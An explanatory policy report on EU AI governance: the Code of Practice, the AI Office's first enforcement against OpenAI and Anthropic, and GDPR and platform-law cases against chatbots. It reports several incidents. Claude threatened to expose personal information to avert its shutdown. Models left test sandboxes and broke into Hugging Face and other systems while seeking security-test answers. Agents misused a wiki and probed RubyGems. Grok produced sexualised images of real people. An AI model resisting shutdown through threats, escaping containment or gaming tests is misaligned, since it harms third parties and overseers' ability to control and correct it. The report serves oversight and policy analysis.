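The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). Infrastructure and cyber incidents have faster deadlines than deaths. This makes sense, even though deaths are graver, because infrastructure and cyber incidents can spread while officials wait for information.

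The Code commits companies to assigning responsibility for risks internally, and it describes one structure that is enough to meet this commitment. A board committee oversees the risks, and the executives who run research and products manage them. Another executive, who is not responsible for research or products, monitors their work. An audit function checks whether the arrangement is adequate. Smaller companies can use a simpler version.

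Companies also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". According to the Code, one sign of this is that a company does not retaliate against workers who give competent authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. This is an example rather than a separate commitment, and it might not protect workers who give such information to a private evaluator such as METR. The drafters considered existing legal protection too limited and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers.

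### Who has signed

The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, included about 26 companies (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

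Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The criticism has some basis, since Article 55 contains nothing about board committees or random samples of test results. But a short legal duty needs some detail before companies can follow it, and those that dislike the Code's version can propose another way to comply. The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were also missing from the September list.

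Meta and the Chinese companies did not sign, but they must still meet the legal duties for any model they offer in the EU and show the Commission that their alternative method is adequate. Many of the 21 signatories are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk, so for the safety chapter, which companies signed matters more than how many.

### Whether following the Code proves compliance

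Sources disagree about whether following the Code provides a presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that it does, while *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that it does not.

The wording of the Act supports the blog post. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. The next sentence grants a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, and does not mention codes. Article 55(2) repeats this distinction for models with systemic risk. The Code's objectives also state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

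Article 56 allows the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but it does not provide that approval creates a presumption of compliance. In its opinion of 1 August 2025, described in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission found that the Code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. That finding does not establish that any particular signatory complies with those duties.

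In a dispute over the developer's tests in the biology example, the company would therefore have to persuade the AI Office that it had both followed the Code and met Article 55. Signing is still useful because the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods would get. Signatories can also use a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to discuss how to apply the Code.

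### Companies choose their own acceptable risk

The Code describes how companies should decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it sets no common limit. If two developers found the same biological capability in their models, one could release its model with filters while the other held its model back. Both could be following the Code if their reasons were good enough.

CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this freedom but points out that companies have to define their limits in advance. This improves on a purely voluntary framework because a company cannot quietly raise its tolerance for risk once a promising model is ready for sale. A signatory can still update its framework shortly before a release, but it must explain the change in a log and send the new version to the AI Office.

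A single limit for all companies would be fairer, but it would require a reliable way to measure, for example, how much a chatbot increases the chance of a biological attack, and no such measure exists. The drafters accepted that the best methods for understanding these models are still developing. Much therefore depends on whether the AI Office, which has had the power to pursue weak justifications since August 2026, is willing to reject them.

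### Exceptions to outside evaluation

A company can skip the external evaluation before release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences. The company must also be unaware of any change that would materially increase the risk. This spares companies from hiring evaluators for every small update.

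The choice of reference model is more open to criticism. A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception could therefore rest on an older model that no outsider had examined for these risks. The exception is unlikely to help a company release a model that clearly improves on its earlier ones, because the new model would score higher than the reference.

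The other exception applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the shortage may often be real. But the company judges who is qualified, which gives it some influence over whether the exception applies.

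Before the Code was finished, experts had already recommended outside checks. In a 2024 survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. These figures measure opinion, not how much harm audits prevent, but they make a broad reading of the exceptions harder to defend.

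The Code also leaves a gap before release. It covers the whole life of a model and calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development, but it guarantees a full assessment, including external evaluation, only before a model goes on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before then. OpenAI addresses that period more directly by reviewing new research models before staff may use them, although it adopted this review voluntarily and can withdraw it.

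### How well the rules fit AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is a poor fit for AI agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision. Their reason is that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when it goes on sale. An agent's risks also depend on which tools it can use and what it encounters while working.

An Anthropic experiment illustrates the problem. The company let its model Claude run a small office shop, and Claude was competent at some parts of the job but easy to exploit in others. It found suitable drinks suppliers, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees large discounts when they asked. A later version ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

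The EU's safety rules largely do not cover errors of this kind, because running a vending machine is not a high-risk use and a lost console is not a systemic risk. That may be right, since a shop owner can stop using a bad agent and ordinary contract law can deal with many disputes. Similar errors are a more serious concern when an agent manages payments or computer systems for thousands of companies, because they could spread before anyone noticed.

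The Code deals better with agents that resist control. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude had access to a fictional company's emails and learned that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Loss of control is one of four risks that the Code requires companies to assess. The Code lists deception, harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals and collusion with other AI systems among its possible sources. Companies also have to test a model with the kinds of tools it is likely to use, not just ask it questions.

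Gardhouse and colleagues recognise these strengths and find that the Code requires much more protection against misuse than the Act does. They still object that it leaves providers a great deal of discretion, and that a model provider cannot foresee every danger that appears once another firm turns the model into an agent. The Code partly addresses this by requiring providers to monitor models after release and reassess them if their tools or uses change materially.

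That still depends on what the provider can see. If an accounting firm connects a model to its clients' bank accounts in an unusual way, the provider may learn of this only after something goes wrong. The firm knows from the start, but the Code's safety chapter applies only to the model's provider.

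## The AI Office's first enforcement: OpenAI and Anthropic

On 2 August 2026, a year after the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the AI Office gained the power to compel providers to hand over information it could previously only request. The Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks later, and by December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

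### The powers, from a request to a fine

The powers belong to the Commission, and the AI Office does most of the work.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers from a provider | The request must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
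| Measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The percentage gives the higher amount once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

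The Commission can also fine a provider that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that does not answer a first request can expect a second, and then risks a fine.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. Officials can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access the provider gives its own staff. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what they do with the model, because a company could otherwise watch the tests and work out what the officials suspected.

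When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with OpenAI, so the Commission may have to choose between independence and expertise.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the file. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine, and any step in its investigation interrupts that period. It can use its other powers before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases with a risk of serious harm, it can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market.

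Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can only impose fines. However, both Article 93 and the implementing act provide for such restrictions. His practical objection, that a banned model might remain available on the internet, is sounder. Although a company can block European users from a model that runs on its own servers, nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

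### The dispute over access to Mythos

In spring 2026, during its year without enforcement powers, the Commission sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful cyberattack capabilities, but could not require the company to provide it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described regulators as dependent on companies to grant access voluntarily.

OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's difficulty. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks on the subject, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security weaknesses. The Commission welcomed the offer, but it still needed access to Mythos, because testing one company's model reveals little about what another's can do.

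Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The offer probably helped, because ENISA supports the Commission's own cybersecurity staff. But the AI Office also has to consider biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, which are outside ENISA's speciality.

Relations with the European Parliament were worse. A committee had asked Anthropic's head of public policy to testify in July, and the company sent a colleague instead. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak concluded that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe", according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. The colleague told the committee that Anthropic welcomed constructive conversations with the AI Office and ENISA. The choice of witness is weak evidence of the company's attitude to Europe either way. Events that spring did show that the Commission had no effective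 response to a company that refused or delayed.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Parliament that requests for information and for access to models would become mandatory in August.

### The July breaches

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models had left a closed test environment and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

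GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model took part, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*. They were looking for the answers to a security test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo, writing for Reuters on Friday 31 July, dates the disclosure to Thursday, while McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, dates it to Friday. Thursday is more likely because Commission officials were already answering questions about it on Friday. The time difference between California and Brussels could explain the later date.

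### Who told the Commission, and when

Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Commission officials, however, told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them directly before going public, Foo reports.

Both accounts could be true. Companies report incidents to the AI Office, not to members of parliament, so the Office may have known without telling Benifei. Euractiv later reported that OpenAI had formally notified the Office of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, which supports the officials' account.

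OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. The officials' remarks do not establish whether OpenAI met that deadline, because "before going public" does not specify how long before. The remarks also do not resolve Benifei's broader complaint, since the Commission heard about the breach from the company that had caused it.

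### The requests of August and October

Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv on 26 August that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were sent on 24 August. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not consider them simple.

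Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received an information request. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies had to say how they comply with copyright rules, while only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55, which sets out their additional safety duties.

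In its safety questions, the Commission asked companies how they secure their models, including against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen said some leading developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

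The next questions concerned the breaches themselves rather than companies' general practices. On 14 October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests. Virkkunen spoke about the requests in Dublin the same day but named no companies.

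Five days earlier, Virkkunen had told the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the Office, that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Panel had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and how far AI is speeding up its own development, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

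*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions closely resemble those Bloomberg's sources date to October, so they may be the same set or a follow-up.

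The question about monitoring matters because developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this offers little practical protection. Even if a reader may be able to spot the problem in one record afterwards, a company has to flag it in time across millions of records.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December). Euronews's word "investigating" was accurate in the everyday sense, but the Commission had announced no formal proceedings as of 6 December.

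Opening proceedings would give officials few new ways to collect evidence, since they can already demand documents and test models. It would mean the Commission was seriously considering a fine.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The Commission has to show that the AI Act applied to the breaches before it can fine either company for them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

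The argument that the Hugging Face breach falls outside the Act has four premises:

1. The Act does not apply to the testing of a model before it goes on the market.
2. The breach happened during a test.
3. The model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never released.
4. The duties in Article 55 begin only when a provider puts a model on the market.

OpenAI therefore had no duty under the Act to assess that model's risks or report what it did. Küsters, of the think tank cep, thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* sets out the third and fourth premises. The third is based on OpenAI's own account of which model did most of the damage.

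People who think the Act does apply have attacked this argument at different points.

Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already released and available in Europe, and that OpenAI must secure it and report serious incidents involving it. The July testing of Sol took place after its release, so the exemption for pre-release testing does not obviously cover it. OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model carried out most of the break-in. The Commission would then need to establish what Sol contributed, which the company's records could show.

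Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. His view fits the purpose of the exemption, which assumes that a test affects nobody outside the laboratory, but it fits the wording less well. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data on whether it meets the rules. This definition describes a planned trial, and neither company planned to test its models on other people's computers.

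Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This suggests that legislators expected companies to manage dangers that arise before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A sceptic could reply that the duty covers only models that reach the market. On that reading, a provider must look back at the risks of a model's development once it sells the model, but has no such duty for a model that stays in the laboratory.

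**Internal use may count as placing a model on the market.** The Commission told MLex that it might, and that it would judge each incident separately. Recital 97 of the Act gives this reading some support. Under it, a company's own model is exempt only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to what it sells and do not affect people's rights, and models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and running a safety test is an odd example of placing a model on the market.

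The argument based on Sol looks safest for the Commission because it requires no new reading of the exemption. The argument from development would matter more for the future, since it would also cover companies' most capable models in the months before they go on sale. Anthropic's case depends largely on which Claude models were involved and whether each was already on sale in Europe at the time.

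OpenAI slightly weakened the case for exemption by reporting the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office under the Act. A company may file such a report as a precaution, without conceding that it had to, but doing so makes it more awkward to argue later that the Act did not apply.

Enforcement faces two further obstacles besides the exemption. First, under the Act, a systemic risk must significantly affect the EU market, and Hugging Face is an American company. This probably explains why the Commission has asked where the EU was affected. Second, both companies disclosed their breaches before the Commission had the power to fine them. The duties already applied in July, but the companies could argue that fines introduced on 2 August cannot apply to earlier conduct. A failure that continued after that date, such as poor security left unfixed, would be easier to punish.

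Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, finds the Commission's case-by-case approach too uncertain and wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption. He told MLex that if a broad reading is correct, the Act needs an update, because the danger arises once the technology exists, not when a company starts to sell it.

Legislators created the exemption because researchers need to build and test a model before they can know whether it meets the rules, and because a university laboratory could not work under duties written for products. But the exemption treats laboratories as safe, and the summer's breaches suggest that this isn't always true when they work with the most capable models.

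If the Act does not apply, an organisation harmed by an escaped model would have to seek compensation under other laws. The EU proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Benifei about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI product.

### Incidents that companies did not report

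Further cases in September raised the question of which incidents a company has to report. OpenAI agents had used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. Others had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw in the registry. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

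A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). According to the same article, OpenAI did not report the wiki case either. Eleven days earlier, The Next Web had written that OpenAI did report the wiki case, citing the Commission. The two accounts conflict unless one of them counts an informal notice as a report.

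Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not explicitly mention hacking. The Code of Practice covers cybersecurity breaches for its signatories, but they still have to decide which ones are serious.

OpenAI seems to interpret the reporting duty narrowly, Euractiv suggests, since it reported the Hugging Face case, the gravest one known. A threshold has some merit, because an Office with a few dozen safety staff could be overwhelmed by reports of minor misbehaviour. But each company judges its own incidents, and if it doesn't report one, officials have nothing to check that judgement against. On 16 September OpenAI published more cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

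Outsiders uncovered several of these incidents. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, and independent researchers found the activity on the wiki and RubyGems. The AI Office discovered none of the three. In Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), Benifei said that the Office must obtain access to models and evaluate them independently, rather than "rely on corporate self-reporting".

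### How many people do the work

The Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández describes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen said that most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Other counts of safety staff are slightly lower. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the Office had 145 staff, with 38 working on safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36. Staff turnover or different ways of counting could explain these small differences.

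Reports also disagree about whether the Office is getting more staff. McNeil wrote on 31 July that it was expanding by 38 people who would begin to monitor AI companies. Soares had written a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed 38 extra posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more reliable because it includes the source of the money and the condition attached to it.

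Even if the budget includes these posts, they may do little to strengthen the supervision of frontier models. The Commission proposed 38 new posts, the same number it had earlier estimated the Office would need for its added duties under the 2026 amendment alone.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should focus its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible because a handful of developers account for most of the systemic risk. Touzet also warned against looking only at risks that have already caused an incident. Cyberattacks now have the Office's attention, but a biological attack might happen without a smaller incident first.

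The Office can draw on some outside help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the Code's drafters had asked. Companies that build on a model can also report problems with it, which may reveal failures the provider never sees. A third of the Scientific Panel's members (20 if all 60 seats are filled) can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, but the Office can refuse.

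US political pressure is a constraint as well as staff numbers. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American. Before August, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders to urge them to use the new powers early, and Touzet expects the first three to six months to set a pattern for years. The Commission sent its first requests within a month, but four months after the powers began it had not announced any evaluation, ordered measure or fine against a model provider.

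### The open letter to the European Council

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three nonprofits that work on AI policy, wrote an open letter about the matter to the EU's national leaders in the European Council. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk summarises the letter's demands.

The letter asks the Commission to enforce the AI Act and the Code of Practice in full, following its requests for information with the remaining steps, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. Taken literally, this goes beyond what the evidence yet supports, because removing a model makes sense only if the providers' answers or a test reveal a danger that smaller measures cannot fix. But the Commission could evaluate a model without first deciding that its provider broke the law, and an evaluation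 would give it evidence that does not come from the company.

The letter's second demand is for the ability to verify what companies declare. The strictest duties depend on what providers report, including the computing power they used and their models' test results. A provider that understated its training compute could stay below the threshold for systemic risk, and the paperwork would not reveal it.

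The letter also calls for the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Such a body could help with incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which a company in one country may harm users in many others. But it would take years to set up and would still need its own inspectors.

Verification could start sooner, because officials already have the power to repeat a company's tests. With its present safety staff, the Office could probably do this for only a few models at a time.

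## Data protection and platform laws applied to chatbots

In March 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to almost any use of information about identifiable people. European regulators have since used the GDPR and newer laws on online platforms against several other chatbots.

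The GDPR covers chatbots because developers train them on text that contains personal details, and because users type in more. A company needs a legal ground for using this data, such as consent. Another ground is a "legitimate interest", such as improving a product, provided that people's interests do not outweigh it. The company must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate and take special care with children.

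### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, issued its order. Its president could act alone because the matter was urgent, but the order would lapse unless the full authority ratified it at a meeting within 30 days, according to a translation of the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023).

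The bug prompted the investigation, but the order cited broader problems, which Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, summarise:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting and using their data (Article 13 of the GDPR).
- It had no proper legal ground for training its models on that data (Article 6).
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people (Article 5, which requires accuracy).
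- It did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum age of 13 (Articles 8 and 25).

The accuracy finding could have had the widest effect. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot's statements about people are true, so a strict reading of Article 5 might make every chatbot unlawful. The Garante required less than guaranteed accuracy in its conditions for ChatGPT's return, listed in its *ChatGPT* (2023).

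| Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Show people a clear notice about data use before they sign up | 30 April 2023 |
| Rely on consent or legitimate interest, instead of a contract, to train on users' data | 30 April |
| Let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April |
| Let people who do not use ChatGPT object to training on their data | 30 April |
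| Run an information campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for checking ages | 31 May |
| Keep out children under 13, and older minors without parental consent | 30 September |

OpenAI also had to start immediately asking users their age at sign-up. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that by then OpenAI had given users across Europe a form to keep their chats out of training. Italy's order had therefore improved the service for people in other countries too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force on ChatGPT.

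Most of these changes affected the website and the company's paperwork. The Garante did not make OpenAI retrain the model or remove the data already used to train it, which would have been far more expensive.

### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. It found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 data breach, had begun training without identifying a legal ground, and had not carried out the information campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

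The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a European base answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up an Irish company on 24 March 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised that company as OpenAI's European base in February 2024, almost nine months before the Garante's decision.

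The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the move. The court disagreed, following a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board that a case moves with the company until an authority reaches a final decision. Otherwise, a court would have to examine the alleged breaches just to find out which authority could investigate them.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits. That description fits the fine, but the judgment did not undo the changes OpenAI had made to ChatGPT three years earlier.

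The remaining questions now fall to the DPC. Having a single authority spares companies conflicting decisions from different countries, but it also lets a company move an unfinished case to another country by opening an office there. Critics consider the DPC slow. The privacy group noyb said in 2025 that the DPC had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had issued against large companies. Many of those fines were under appeal, so the courts account for part of the delay.

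### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had acted against a smaller chatbot before it acted against ChatGPT. On 2 February 2023 it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, a chatbot designed as a virtual friend. It was concerned that Replika gave children unsuitable answers and had no real age check. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and opened a new investigation into how the company trained its model. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists only one GDPR fine in this field, the annulled one, and omits Luka's.

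On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the Garante had little direct power over companies with no European office. Italy's consumer authority had more success under a different law, closing its case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers could be false.

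### Grok and three regulators

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Grok posted many of the results on X. LexisNexis (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days. Three regulators opened cases against X within six weeks.

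| Regulator and law | Opened in 2026 | Legal question | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, under the Online Safety Act | 12 January | Did X assess the risk of illegal images, take proportionate steps to protect users from them and remove them quickly? | Open, with a narrower scope since October |
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act (DSA) | 26 January | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | Open |
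| Ireland's DPC, under the GDPR | 17 February | Did X have a legal ground for using people's data in this way, and did it build in protection? | Open, with no decision announced |

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services each year and reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content (the AI Act uses the term differently). Platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission's investigation of Grok and X covers this duty (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

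X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The argument is convincing for the version of Grok that replied to users publicly on X. If X could leave that version out, any platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by treating it as a separate product.

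The standalone Grok app and website are harder to regulate under platform law. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate them for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. The Act does cover pornographic images, but the duty it imposes is to check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore act on an illegal image of a woman made by Grok only if the image appeared on X.

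Data protection law does not have this gap, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever a company processes it. Britain's data protection authority opened an investigation of both X and xAI. In the Irish case, the Data Protection Commission (2026) is also examining whether X carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before a company uses data in ways likely to put people at high risk.

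The cases put early pressure on the companies but have not ended the problem. In January, xAI announced technical limits on image generation. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June. In a stock-market filing, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

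While gathering evidence, Ofcom also found that some users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X fixed this immediately, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without making findings. It is still investigating illegal content and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

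The Commission's case could take much longer. It opened proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules, such as the AI Act's new ban on intimate-image systems, or better enforcement of its existing rules. Better enforcement would help, but the DSA is weak against standalone apps that make such images because it mainly controls how the images spread on platforms.

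### What an injured person must prove

None of these proceedings compensates the people in the pictures, but they can claim damages under the GDPR for misuse of their data. A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers injuries caused by faulty products and explicitly includes software and AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

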